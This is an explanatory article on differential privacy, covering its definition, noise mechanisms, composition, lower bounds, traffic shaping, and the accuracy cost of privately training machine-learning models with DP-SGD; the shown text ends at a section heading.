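# The cost of worst-case guarantees: differential privacy in machine learning and traffic analysis

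## What does differential privacy promise, and against whom?

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on programs that publish results from confidential data. A program satisfies it if adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of anything the program might publish. Anyone who sees the results then learns almost nothing that depends on whether that person took part. Programs usually achieve this by adding random noise to the true answer before publishing it. The idea dates from 2006, and statistical agencies, browser makers and phone makers have since used it. Machine-learning researchers train models with it, and network researchers have adapted it to disguise the pattern of encrypted traffic.

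The noise makes published counts slightly wrong, causes models trained with it to make more mistakes, and adds data or delays to disguised network connections. People disagree about whether the protection is worth these drawbacks, and the dispute now involves the US government. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order in force since 4 June 2026, bans added noise from all statistics that the US Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) cites concerns that noise made the figures less accurate and less trustworthy. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines objected that the Census Bureau had chosen differential privacy for the 2020 census because it kept the figures more useful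 than any other method that stopped a known attack. Desfontaines expects the ban to make the statistics less useful, less confidential or both.

### Why names and totals are not enough

Removing names from a dataset does little to protect the people in it. Latanya Sweeney showed that ZIP code, birth date and sex together singled out 87.1% of respondents to the 1990 US census, as Cyffers recounts in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025). Anyone with a list that pairs those three facts with names, such as a voter roll, can restore the missing names.

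Publishing only totals also fails to protect privacy. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) describe an attacker querying a medical database that includes a Mr X. The attacker asks how many people in the database have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. Both answers are totals over a large group, but the difference between them shows whether Mr X has the trait.

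An attacker who asks enough questions can go further and rebuild most of the hidden data. Dwork and Roth state as a general law that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy, whatever protection the data holder uses. Anyone who answers many questions about confidential data must therefore give up some accuracy or detail to protect it, with or without differential privacy. Differential privacy adds to that loss because it requires the protection to hold in the worst case.

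### The definition

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the updated text of the 2006 paper that introduced the idea, start from neighbouring inputs: two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one more person's record. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

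Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If we ignore δ, no outcome may be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's record as without it. The rule also applies with D and D′ swapped, so the record can't make any outcome less likely by more than the same factor. The number ε is the privacy budget. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8.

A survey technique from 1965 illustrates the definition. Each respondent flips a coin in private before answering an embarrassing yes-or-no question. If it lands heads, the respondent tells the truth. If it lands tails, the respondent flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is "yes" therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm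 of 3, about 1.1, and δ is zero. A "yes" does not prove that the respondent's true answer is "yes", but a researcher who knows the coin's odds can still estimate how many true answers in the group are "yes".

The second parameter, δ, is an allowance for exceeding the ε limit, and it has to be very small. For example, suppose a program picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record. Changing one record alters the output with probability 1/n, so the program satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, although it exposes somebody every time it runs. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, use this program as a warning and calculate that the guarantee becomes meaningful once δ falls below about ε²/n. For a million people and ε = 1, δ would have to be below about one in a million.

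A stated ε also depends on what counts as one record. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) notes that some deployments protect everything a user ever contributes, while others protect only one day of a user's data or a single action. An ε of 1 per user per day is a much weaker promise to a daily user than an ε of 1 per user. The value also depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. If they differ by swapping one person for another, rather than by adding or removing one, the same algorithm can have twice the ε, because a swap is a removal followed by an addition.

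### How much noise the promise requires

The amount of noise depends on the calculation's sensitivity, which is the most its result can change between neighbouring inputs. One person changes a count by at most 1, so a count has sensitivity 1. The sensitivity of a sum of incomes is the largest income the program will accept, so programs cap each person's contribution before adding them up.

For a calculation f with sensitivity Δ, the Laplace mechanism publishes f(D) plus a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, so shifting it by Δ changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ ÷ scale), which is e^ε. Since one person can shift the true answer by at most Δ, they can't make any published value more than e^ε times as likely.

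The typical error (standard deviation) of a count protected with Laplace noise is 1.4/ε, regardless of the dataset's size. At ε = 1, the count is typically off by one or two, which is negligible in a count of ten million people but can swamp a count of three people in a hamlet.

The Gaussian mechanism draws its noise from the bell curve and needs a δ above zero. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, give the usual setting, which applies for ε below 1:

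σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ/ε

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Δ measures the change in the result as a straight-line distance instead of a sum of absolute changes. The Gaussian mechanism adds more noise than the Laplace mechanism to a single count. With ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, σ is about 10.6, against 2.8 for Laplace noise. But the Gaussian mechanism needs less noise for long lists of numbers. Suppose one record can shift each of 10,000 published numbers by 1. The absolute changes add up to 10,000 but the straight-line distance is 100, so each number needs Gaussian noise of about 1,060 or Laplace noise of about 28,000. Machine-learning models consist of very long lists of numbers, and DP-SGD, the standard method for training them privately, adds Gaussian noise at every training step.

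The same ε can also lead to very different amounts of error depending on who adds the noise. With 10,000 respondents and ε = 1.1, if every respondent uses the coin method, they don't have to trust anyone with their true answers, but the estimated number of "yes" answers has a standard deviation of about 87. If they instead tell the truth to a trusted organisation, which adds Laplace noise once to the total, the standard deviation is about 1.3.

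### Repeated use

The guarantee still holds after post-processing, which means that nothing anyone does to a published result can weaken its protection unless they go back to the confidential data. The same ε applies whatever software an attacker runs on the result, now or in thirty years.

Under the simplest composition rule, privacy budgets add up when a data holder publishes several results about the same people. Dwork and colleagues describe two hospitals with overlapping patients, each of which publishes results with budget ε without consulting the other. A patient of both hospitals still has a guarantee, with budget 2ε. Older methods offer no comparable guarantee. Under k-anonymity, for example, the publisher blurs records until each one matches at least k − 1 others, but Cyffers points out that two such releases of the same data can together single out an individual.

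Composition also accounts for much of the noise that differential privacy adds. A data holder who wants to answer 100 questions within a total privacy budget of 1 can give each question 0.01, which makes the noise on every answer 100 times larger than if there were only one question. Researchers have since proved tighter bounds on the total privacy loss, and training software tracks that total with a program called a privacy accountant, but each additional use of the data still uses up some of the budget.

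Differential privacy's guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of the group it covers. If the budget for one person is ε, the budget for a household with five members in the dataset is 5ε.

### What the worst case covers

The probabilities in the definition come only from the algorithm's random choices, not from the data, so the limit must hold for every dataset, including ones that no census or hospital would ever collect. It must also hold for every record, so the richest person in the country gets the same protection as someone with an average income. Apart from the small allowance δ, it must hold for every output, however improbable. A limit on the average over outputs would be much easier to satisfy, but Dwork and colleagues reject it because, as the random-record program illustrates, it would allow each release to completely expose a few people chosen at random.

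The definition of differential privacy assumes nothing about the attacker, who may know every record except one, or may even hold both candidate datasets and want only to find out which is real. The guarantee holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, whereas encryption normally relies on that power being limited. The attacker's goal does not matter either, since the limit applies to every possible set of outputs and therefore to any conclusion someone might draw from them. The guarantee is therefore threat-agnostic, meaning that the data holder does not have to guess who will attack, or how.

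Kasiviswanathan and Smith express the guarantee in terms of an attacker's beliefs. They compare what the attacker concludes from the real release with what the same attacker would have concluded if one person's record had been replaced by a blank. For small ε, the two conclusions are nearly the same, whatever the attacker believed about the data beforehand and whichever person's record was replaced.

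### What it does not promise

That comparison is between two releases, one with the person's data and one without. Much of the misunderstanding about differential privacy comes from confusing this with a comparison between a release and no release. Suppose a study finds that smoking causes lung disease, and an insurer reads it and raises the premiums of a smoker called Alice. The study has left Alice worse off, but the insurer would have read the same finding and raised the same premiums if she had stayed out of it. Differential privacy therefore counts this as learning about the population and allows it. No definition could forbid such inferences and still let anyone learn anything from a study, because some reader might always know just enough about Alice to apply the finding to her.

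Differential privacy also doesn't protect raw data from the organisation that holds it, or from thieves who break into the server, unless people randomise their answers before handing them over. A proof about an algorithm doesn't automatically cover the software that implements it. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe a flaw in many implementations of the Laplace mechanism. The way computers round decimal numbers left gaps in the noise, and a few queries were enough to break the guarantee.

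### From ε to the success of an attack

The most direct way to read ε is through membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given record was in the training data or the survey. Its success has two sides: the true positive rate, which is the share of real members the attacker finds, and the false positive rate, which is the share of non-members the attacker wrongly accuses. Differential privacy limits how good the combination can be. Writing FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the share of members the attacker misses, Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give two conditions that every attack must obey:

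e^ε · FPR + FNR ≥ 1 − δ

FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose that δ is zero and that the attacker accepts a 1% false positive rate. At ε = 1, the first condition limits the true positive rate to 2.7%, compared with 1% for random accusation. At ε = 8, the first condition no longer limits the true positive rate, and the second allows the attacker to find 99.97% of members. The table shows the limits for other values of ε, and for an attacker who accepts only one false positive per 100,000 non-members.

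| Privacy budget ε | Factor e^ε | Most members found at 1% false positives | Most members found at 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 0.0011% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.0027% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.0074% |
| 4 | 55 | 55% | 0.055% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 3.0% |

At a 1% false positive rate, then, a budget of ε = 8 rules out almost nothing. But an attacker who screens a million non-members at that rate wrongly accuses 10,000 people, which makes the attack useless for many purposes. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023) accordingly describes the attacker's aim as finding as many members as possible at a low false positive rate. At the lower rate in the last column, ε = 8 still prevents the attacker from finding most members. All of these figures are upper bounds, and a real attack may fall far short of them.

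Cyffers argues that people read too much into large budgets. In one of her examples, a phone reports its owner's favourite emoji out of 3,790, but a quarter of the time it substitutes a random other one. The coin survey also gives a true answer three times in four, but its budget is 1.1, while the emoji report's is about 9.3. The example does show that the same ε can carry very different risks. It is less reassuring for an owner whose attacker has already narrowed the choice to two emoji. If the phone then reports one of the two, the odds that it is the true favourite rise more than 11,000-fold. The large budget accurately describes that case, and the disagreement is over how much weight the case deserves.

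Besides membership, attackers may want to learn a record's contents. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and guesses a missing field, such as a diagnosis. Some of these guesses succeed because of patterns in the population, which differential privacy does not hide. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker recovers all or part of a record.

Researchers also attack systems to measure how much they leak. In such a privacy audit, the tester runs membership inference in a setting that favours the attacker, then uses the conditions above to calculate the smallest ε consistent with the attack's results. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) sets out this method. It gives a lower bound on the leak, whereas a mathematical proof gives an upper bound. For example, if an attack finds 20% of members at 1% false positives and δ is zero, the true ε must be at least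 ln(20), about 3.

### Traffic analysis

Network traffic poses a similar problem, even though there is no database. Encryption hides a packet's contents but not its size, timing or direction. Anyone along the route, such as an internet provider or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, can record all three. Inferring the hidden contents from them is called traffic analysis.

In website fingerprinting, the attacker visits a list of sites, records the packet pattern each produces, and trains a classifier to recognise them. The attacker then watches a victim's connection and looks for a match. This works even when the victim uses a virtual private network or the anonymity network Tor, because both hide the site's address but largely preserve the packet pattern. Video fingerprinting relies on the fact that streaming services send films in segments of a few seconds each. A chase scene takes more data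 to encode than a still face, so segment sizes vary, and their sequence can identify the film.

The defence is traffic shaping, which pads, delays or adds packets so that their pattern reveals less. In its most thorough form, constant-rate shaping, the sender transmits packets of one size at fixed intervals, fills them with dummy data when there is nothing to send, and queues real data when there is too much. The observer sees the same pattern whatever the user is doing. Every input therefore produces the same distribution of outputs, which satisfies the definition with ε = 0.

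If traffic is sent at a constant rate, a video that averages 2 megabits per second but peaks at 10 needs a rate of 10 to play without interruption, so an hour of viewing uses 4.5 gigabytes instead of 0.9. A lower constant rate uses less data but delays the busy scenes. The sender also has to keep transmitting after the video ends, because stopping would reveal its length. Differentially private shaping randomises how much the sender transmits in each interval, and aims to use less data by accepting an ε above zero.

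## Why must the noise cover cases that may never occur?

Differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so the noise has to be large enough for the pair whose results differ most. That pair may look nothing like the data the program receives. Noise chosen this way hardly affects some statistics but makes others worthless.

Suppose a town publishes income statistics for 1,001 residents, each with an income between 0 and 1,000,000. Neighbouring datasets here differ only in one resident's income. Changing one income changes the total by at most 1,000,000, and therefore the mean by at most about 1,000. The median is the 501st income when they are sorted. If 501 residents earn nothing and 500 earn 1,000,000, the median is 0. If one resident's income then changes from 0 to 1,000,000, the median becomes 1,000,000. At ε = 1, the Laplace mechanism therefore needs noise of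 scale 1,000 for the mean and 1,000,000 for the median, which is enough to hide whether the median is 0 or 1,000,000.

Real towns do not have such incomes. Many people earn close to the median, so replacing one income usually moves the median only to the next income up or down. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2007) therefore distinguishes local sensitivity from global sensitivity. Local sensitivity is the most that the result can change when someone replaces one record in the dataset at hand. Global sensitivity, which the Laplace mechanism uses, is the largest local sensitivity of any possible dataset. If the 1,001 incomes are evenly spaced (0, 1,000, 2,000 and so on), the median's local sensitivity is 1,000, a thousandth of its global sensitivity.

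Even adding noise to the mean works only because incomes are capped at 1,000,000. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) explains that without a cap, a single income could move the mean by any amount, so no finite amount of noise would be enough.

### Why the noise cannot simply follow the data

The obvious remedy is to scale the noise to local sensitivity, but then the amount of noise gives information away. Nissim and colleagues show this with two neighbouring datasets, which for the town look like this:

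- 502 residents earn nothing and 499 earn 1,000,000. The median is 0, and no single replacement can change it. Local sensitivity is 0, so the program adds no noise and publishes exactly 0.
- 501 residents earn nothing and 500 earn 1,000,000. The median is again 0, but one replacement can move it to 1,000,000. The program adds noise of scale 1,000,000 and almost certainly publishes something other than 0.

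An attacker who knows every income but one can use a single published number to tell these datasets apart, and so learn whether the last resident earns nothing or 1,000,000. No finite ε bounds this leak, because an outcome that is impossible with one dataset is nearly certain with the other.

The noise level must therefore change only slightly between neighbouring datasets. Nissim and colleagues achieve this with smooth sensitivity, which also takes nearby datasets into account but gives them less weight the further away they are:

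S(D) = the maximum over k of e^(−βk) · A_k(D)

Here A_k(D) is the largest local sensitivity of any dataset that differs from D in at most k records, and β sets how quickly the weight falls. Replacing one record changes S by a factor of at most e^β. With β = ε/(2 ln(2/δ)), adding Laplace noise of scale 2S/ε satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

For the evenly spaced incomes, an attacker can alter the k incomes next to the median to open a gap of 1,000 × (k + 1), and one further change then moves the median across it. At ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, β is about 0.034. The weighted gap is largest at k = 28, where it is about 11,000, so the noise scale is about 22,000.

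| Statistic of 1,001 evenly spaced incomes | How the program sets the noise | Laplace scale at ε = 1 | Differentially private? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Global sensitivity | 1,000 | Yes |
| Median | Global sensitivity | 1,000,000 | Yes |
| Median | Local sensitivity | 1,000 | No |
| Median | Smooth sensitivity | 22,000 | Yes, with δ = one in a million |

Smooth sensitivity makes the median usable, although the noise is still 22 times what it would be if scaled to local sensitivity. For some statistics, nobody knows a fast way to compute smooth sensitivity. If δ has to be zero, the noise must also come from a distribution with heavier tails than the Laplace distribution, which makes very large errors more common. In *Smooth Sensitivity Revisited*, Hladík and Tětek propose a new family of noise distributions for the method.

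Dwork and Lei (2009), in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, point to another weakness: one extremely distant outlier can make the noise on a median enormous, even when the local sensitivity is zero. In their own method, propose-test-release, the program proposes a limit on local sensitivity and counts how many records would have to change before the limit failed. One person can alter that count by at most 1, so the program can add a little Laplace noise to it and compare it with a threshold. If the noisy count is too low, the program publishes nothing. Otherwise, it publishes the statistic with noise scaled to the proposed limit. The allowance δ covers the small chance that the noise lets an unsuitable dataset pass.

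For the median, Dwork and Lei divide the income scale into bins and count how many incomes would have to change to push the median out of its bin. The bin width is the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the incomes) divided by the cube root of n, the number of incomes. The threshold for publishing is (ln n)² + 2. With 1,001 evenly spaced incomes, each bin is about 50,000 wide. Changing 25 incomes or fewer is enough to push the median out, which is below the threshold of about 50, so the program publishes nothing. With 100,001 evenly spaced incomes, the threshold is about 135. The program tries two overlapping sets of bins, and in one of them it takes at least 270 changes to push the median out, so the program publishes a median. Liu, Kong and Oh, in *Differential privacy and robust statistics in high dimensions*, extend the approach to estimates with many coordinates.

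Both methods keep the full privacy guarantee for contrived datasets but allow less accurate answers on them. A dataset like the one split between 0 and 1,000,000 gets a very noisy answer or none, and better-behaved datasets no longer need the same amount of noise.

### The effect of dimension

When a program publishes many numbers at once, the worst case includes every direction in which one person could shift them.

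Consider the mean of 10,000 vectors, each a list of numbers with length (straight-line distance from zero) at most 1. In model training, software enforces such a limit through gradient clipping, which shrinks any vector that is too long. Replacing one vector moves the mean by at most 2/10,000, or 0.0002. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the Gaussian mechanism adds noise to each coordinate with standard deviation

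σ = √(2 ln(1.25/0.00001)) × 0.0002/0.5 ≈ 0.0019

The noise in each coordinate is small, but the length of the whole noise vector is about σ times the square root of the number of coordinates. That is 0.019 for 100 coordinates, 0.19 for 10,000 and 1.9 for a million. The true mean can't be longer than 1, so with a million coordinates the noise is nearly twice as long as the true mean can be.

One person can still move the mean by only 0.0002 in total, however many coordinates it has. But that movement could be entirely along any one coordinate, so the program has to add the full noise to all of them. An estimate along one direction chosen in advance, such as the average of a single coordinate, still has an error of only about 0.002.

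More data reduces the problem. With 210,000 vectors and a δ of one in a million, the noise over a million coordinates has a length of about 0.1.

### Bounds that no private algorithm can beat

*Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, 2013) proved that, in general, no differentially private algorithm can avoid this growth. The result covers records with d yes-or-no attributes and algorithms that estimate the share of "yes" answers for every attribute to within 1/3, which is a very loose requirement. With a constant ε and a δ well below 1/n, any such private algorithm needs roughly √d records, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without privacy, about ln d records are enough for the sample to reflect the population. For a million attributes, that is about 1,000 records with privacy and about 14 without, before constant factors. If δ is zero,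 the requirement for private algorithms rises from √d to d.

Their proof uses fingerprinting codes, a tool against piracy. A film distributor can hide a different string of zeros and ones in each customer's copy. Pirates may blend several copies to conceal who leaked the film, but in positions where all their strings agree, the blended string must match them. A fingerprinting code is a set of strings designed so that the distributor can still identify at least one of the pirates.

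Bun and colleagues treat each person's record as one of these strings. Where everyone in the dataset has the same bit, an estimate accurate to within 1/3 rounds to that bit. The rounded estimates therefore form a valid pirate copy, and the tracing method identifies someone whose record the algorithm used, which a differentially private algorithm can't allow. The best codes need strings of length about n² to protect against n pirates, so tracing works when d is at least about n², and a private algorithm needs more than about √d records to avoid it. Bun and colleagues note that later researchers linked this tracing method to an attack by Homer and colleagues on public genetic datasets.

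Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, used the same technique to bound the cost of private training. They studied convex problems, in which the loss (the measure of a model's error) has no misleading local minima. They assumed that each record's loss changes at a limited rate as the parameters change, and that the parameters must stay within a region of limited size. With both limits set to 1, for every (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm there is a dataset on which the average loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at least about

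√p/(εn)

where p is the number of parameters. The formula leaves out constant factors and applies until the excess reaches its maximum of about 1. For a million parameters, 10,000 records and ε = 0.5, it gives 0.2. With δ = 0, p replaces √p. The difficult cases are not exotic: the losses are simple linear functions, and the records are lists of equally large positive and negative numbers. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at a guaranteed minimum rate, the bound is p/(ε²n²), or 0.04 in the same example.

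Bun and colleagues also proved their bound for records drawn independently from a population whose attributes are unrelated to each other, so it applies to more than contrived datasets. *On the Gradient Complexity of Private Optimization with Private Oracles* (2025) gives a version with explicit constants for the mean of such random data. To keep the expected error below 1/6, an algorithm must read at least √d/(18√ln(1/δ)) records, where d is the number of coordinates. For a dataset of 10,000 records with a million coordinates each, and the largest δ that the theorem allows, the minimum is only 11 records. A low figure is not surprising, because the theorem covers privacy budgets as weak as ε = ln(1/δ), about 25 here. Such bounds establish how the number of records needed grows with dimension much more firmly than they establish the number needed in a particular case.

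### What escapes the bounds

Privacy error shrinks faster than sampling error as the dataset grows. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) cites a 2019 result on the loss of privately trained models on new data. Apart from logarithmic factors, the best achievable excess loss is the larger of two quantities: the excess loss any learner has from seeing only a sample, and the excess loss privacy causes on the training data. For the convex problems above, sampling contributes about 1/√n and privacy about √p/(εn). The two are equal when n = p/ε². At ε = 0.5, that is 400 records for a model with 100 parameters and four million records for a model with a million. With more records than that, sampling contributes more error than privacy does.

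A problem can also have many parameters but only a few directions that strongly affect the loss. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) analysed DP-SGD on convex problems where the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the parameters, lies mostly within a few dimensions. DP-SGD still adds noise in every direction, but noise does little harm in directions that barely affect the loss.

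Their condition limits how much of the gradient lies outside its k most important directions. If that remainder shrinks at least as fast as k^(−c), for some c above 1/2, the excess loss on the training data is about

(1/(εn))^(2c/(1+2c))

leaving out constants and logarithms. The number of parameters does not appear. With c = 1, 10,000 records and ε = 0.5, the formula gives about 0.003 for a model of any size, compared with the general bound of 0.2 for a million parameters. The result requires the parameters to be free to take any value. When they must stay within a fixed region, the dimension-dependent bound still applies, even if the gradients occupy only a few dimensions. Li and colleagues found that a few directions accounted for most of the gradient when they fine-tuned language models, which may explain why large models can train well under differential privacy. Neural networks are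 not convex, so the theorem supports that explanation without proving it.

The bounds also do not bind guarantees that assume a known distribution for the data, such as PAC privacy.

### What any privacy protection requires

Differential privacy reduces accuracy for three reasons. Any effective protection requires some distortion, covering the worst case requires extra noise, and loose analysis adds noise that isn't needed. Work that predates differential privacy shows how large the first, unavoidable loss can be.

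In 2003, Dinur and Nissim described two reconstruction attacks, which *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains in detail. Each of n people has a secret yes-or-no value, and the attacker knows some other facts that tell them apart. The attacker repeatedly asks how many people who fit some description have the value "yes", and receives approximate answers.

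In the more powerful attack, the attacker asks about every possible group of the n people, which takes 2^n questions, and then picks any list of secrets that fits all the answers. If every answer is off by at most 5% of n, the list is correct for at least 80% of the people. To see why, suppose the list wrongly says "no" for more than 10% of the people. The attacker asked about exactly that group, and its true count differs from the list's count by more than 10% of n. The two counts can't both be within 5% of n of the published answer, so the attacker would have rejected the list. The same argument limits wrong "yes" entries to 10%.

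Asking 2^n questions about a large dataset of n people is impossible in practice, but the other attack needs only a number of random questions proportional to n, and an ordinary computer can solve the resulting equations. It succeeds if the errors in the answers are well below √n. If a data holder answers on the order of 10,000 such questions about 10,000 people, the attack therefore exposes almost everyone unless the answers are off by roughly 100 people. This holds for any method of protection because the attack depends only on how accurate the answers are.

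The √n limit does not apply to some types of question. Cohen and colleagues give the examples of histograms and threshold questions ("how many people earn less than x?"), where differentially private answers can be much more accurate. They also stress that preventing reconstruction does not guarantee privacy. If a data holder discarded a random half of the records and answered from the rest, no attacker could recover 75% of the secrets, but the answers might reveal everything about the people whose records were kept.

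Differential privacy requires more noise than this minimum, though not always much more. In the earlier example of 10,000 numbers, each of which one record can shift by 1, the Gaussian noise at ε = 0.5 was about 1,060. That is roughly ten times the level at which reconstruction starts to fail. The ratio is approximate because the reconstruction result leaves out a constant. Both levels grow in proportion to √n when the number of questions matches the number of people.

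Some of the distortion that comes with higher dimension is also unavoidable. The tracing method behind the fingerprinting bound works on random data with unrelated attributes, so even a guarantee that covered only typical datasets of that kind would need substantial distortion to prevent tracing.

### What the worst case adds

The amount of extra noise needed to cover the worst case varies enormously between statistics. For the median of the 1,001 evenly spaced incomes, switching from global to smooth sensitivity reduced the noise 45-fold, so nearly all the original noise was there to cover datasets unlike the real one.

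Adapting the noise to the dataset reduces the error much less for a mean. In *Instance-Optimal Moment Estimation in the Add-Remove Model of Differential Privacy*, Takakura (2026) compared the smallest error that a private algorithm can achieve near a given dataset with the smallest worst-case error. The analysis covers large datasets with δ = 0 and values between −R and R, where neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record. The smallest squared error near a dataset with mean μ is proportional to (R + |μ|)². It is lowest when the mean is in the middle of the permitted range and up to four times higher when the mean is close to either end, so the typical error varies by at most a factor of two.

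The gain is even smaller for incomes, because most are far below the cap. For a large town with a mean income of 40,000 and a permitted range of 0 to 1,000,000, Takakura's formula allows a typical error only 4% below the worst case. Lowering the cap to 200,000 would help much more, because it cuts the noise to a fifth, but it would understate the mean if anyone earns more than that.

### What loose analysis adds

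A program may also add more noise than its guarantee requires, because nobody has yet found a better algorithm or proved that less noise is enough. Either advance can remove the excess noise without weakening anyone's privacy.

Bassily and colleagues reduced the best known error bound for general convex problems by a factor of about √n, which is 100 for 10,000 records. Their algorithm closely resembled earlier versions of noisy gradient descent, and the improvement came mainly from a privacy proof that accounted for the random choice of a record at each step. An observer can't be sure which steps used a particular person's record, so each step reveals less about that person, and the algorithm can run for many more steps under the same privacy guarantee. The resulting error matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors, so little of this kind of waste remains for those problems.

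Methods for answering large sets of counting questions improved even more. Adding independent noise to every answer requires records in proportion to the square root of the number of questions. Bun and colleagues recount that later researchers reduced this to about √d times the logarithm of the number of questions, where d is the number of attributes in each record. For a trillion questions and 100 yes-or-no attributes, the requirement falls from about a million records to about 300, ignoring constant factors and holding accuracy fixed. Private multiplicative weights, the algorithm that achieves this, would take impractically long with 100 attributes. *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (2026) describes its error as optimal for the hardest sets of counting questions, so there is little room to improve its accuracy in general.

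## How much accuracy do machine-learning models lose when trained with differential privacy?

Error bounds for private training mostly cover convex problems, not neural networks, so researchers measure the accuracy loss in networks by experiment. The results vary widely. In one study, a language model learned first from public text and then privately from new articles. The share of correct claims in its writing was 2.5 to 6 percentage points lower than after the same training without privacy. A language model that Google trained privately from the start scored 3 to 29 points below a newer non-private model of the same size, depending on the test. Much of the difference comes from how the standard training method works.

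### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent repeatedly computes the average gradient for a batch of training examples and moves the model's parameters a short way in the direction that reduces the loss. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) introduced DP-SGD, which limits how much any one example can affect each move and adds noise to hide that effect. DP-SGD adds noise throughout training because researchers usually can't calculate a tight limit on how much one example affects the finished parameters. Without that limit, the simpler method of adding noise once, at the end, would require enough noise for the worst case, which would ruin the model.

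Each step of DP-SGD has six parts:

1. The software picks each of the N training examples with a small probability q, which gives a batch of about qN.
2. It computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient, shrinking any that is longer than a threshold C to length C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
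5. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the parameters.
6. The privacy accountant adds the step's privacy loss to the running total.

**Sampling.** Picking examples at random strengthens the guarantee, as in Bassily and colleagues' proof. But random access is slow when a dataset doesn't fit in memory, so most training software shuffles the data and works through it in order. Ertan and van Dijk (2026) point out in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that many developers train on shuffled batches but calculate ε as if they had sampled independently. Shuffling has weaker provable guarantees, so the true ε may be higher than the stated one.

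Ordinary training needs only the average gradient of a batch, which software can compute without storing each example's gradient. DP-SGD has to measure and clip each example's gradient first. For a model with a billion parameters, one gradient takes up about 4 gigabytes at standard precision, so holding all the gradients for a batch of 1,000 would need about 4 terabytes. The software therefore processes a few examples at a time. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes how Google trained a model of this size on 2,048 chips, each of which processed four examples at once, 64 times per update.

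Clipping can change the direction of an update as well as its size. Suppose nine examples each pull a parameter up by 1 and a tenth pulls it down by 9. The average pull is zero, so ordinary training leaves the parameter where it is. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, the tenth example's pull shrinks to 1, the average becomes 0.8 upwards, and training moves the parameter up. Adding more data with the same mix of examples doesn't remove this bias.

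A higher clipping threshold, C, reduces the bias but increases the noise in proportion. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) warns that too high a threshold can add enough noise to make the result useless. Many researchers instead set C low enough to clip nearly every gradient, as McKenna, Huang and colleagues did in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025). Once almost all gradients are longer than C, lowering it further shrinks the clipped gradients and the noise together, and a higher learning rate can compensate.

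The noise has a typical length of σC√p, where σ is the noise multiplier, C is the clipping limit and p is the number of parameters. Dividing by the batch size B reduces this length to σC√p/B, while the average of the clipped gradients is at most C long. VaultGemma has about a billion parameters, a noise multiplier of 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 examples, so its noise is about 0.04C long. With the same multiplier and batches of 1,000, the noise would be about 19C long, far longer than the average clipped gradient.

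Larger batches help only up to a point, because they make each person's example more likely to be in a given batch, and σ eventually has to rise to compensate. McKenna and colleagues put the point of diminishing returns at a batch size of roughly N√(ε/T), where T is the number of steps. Beyond that size, the noise in each averaged update is proportional to √T/(εN), according to the formula in Abadi and colleagues' paper, so only more data, a larger privacy budget or fewer steps can reduce it.

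Better accounting of the privacy loss reduces the noise needed for a given privacy guarantee, without changing the training algorithm. Abadi and colleagues give an example with 10,000 steps, batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. The best earlier composition theorem gave ε = 9.34. Their moments accountant, which tracks the distribution of the privacy loss in more detail, gives ε = 1.26 for the same run.

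Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal report that DP-SGD's results also depend heavily on the clipping threshold, noise multiplier, learning rate and batch size, and even on the activation function (the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input). A comparison that uses settings chosen for ordinary training will therefore exaggerate the accuracy lost to differential privacy.

### Why rare cases lose most

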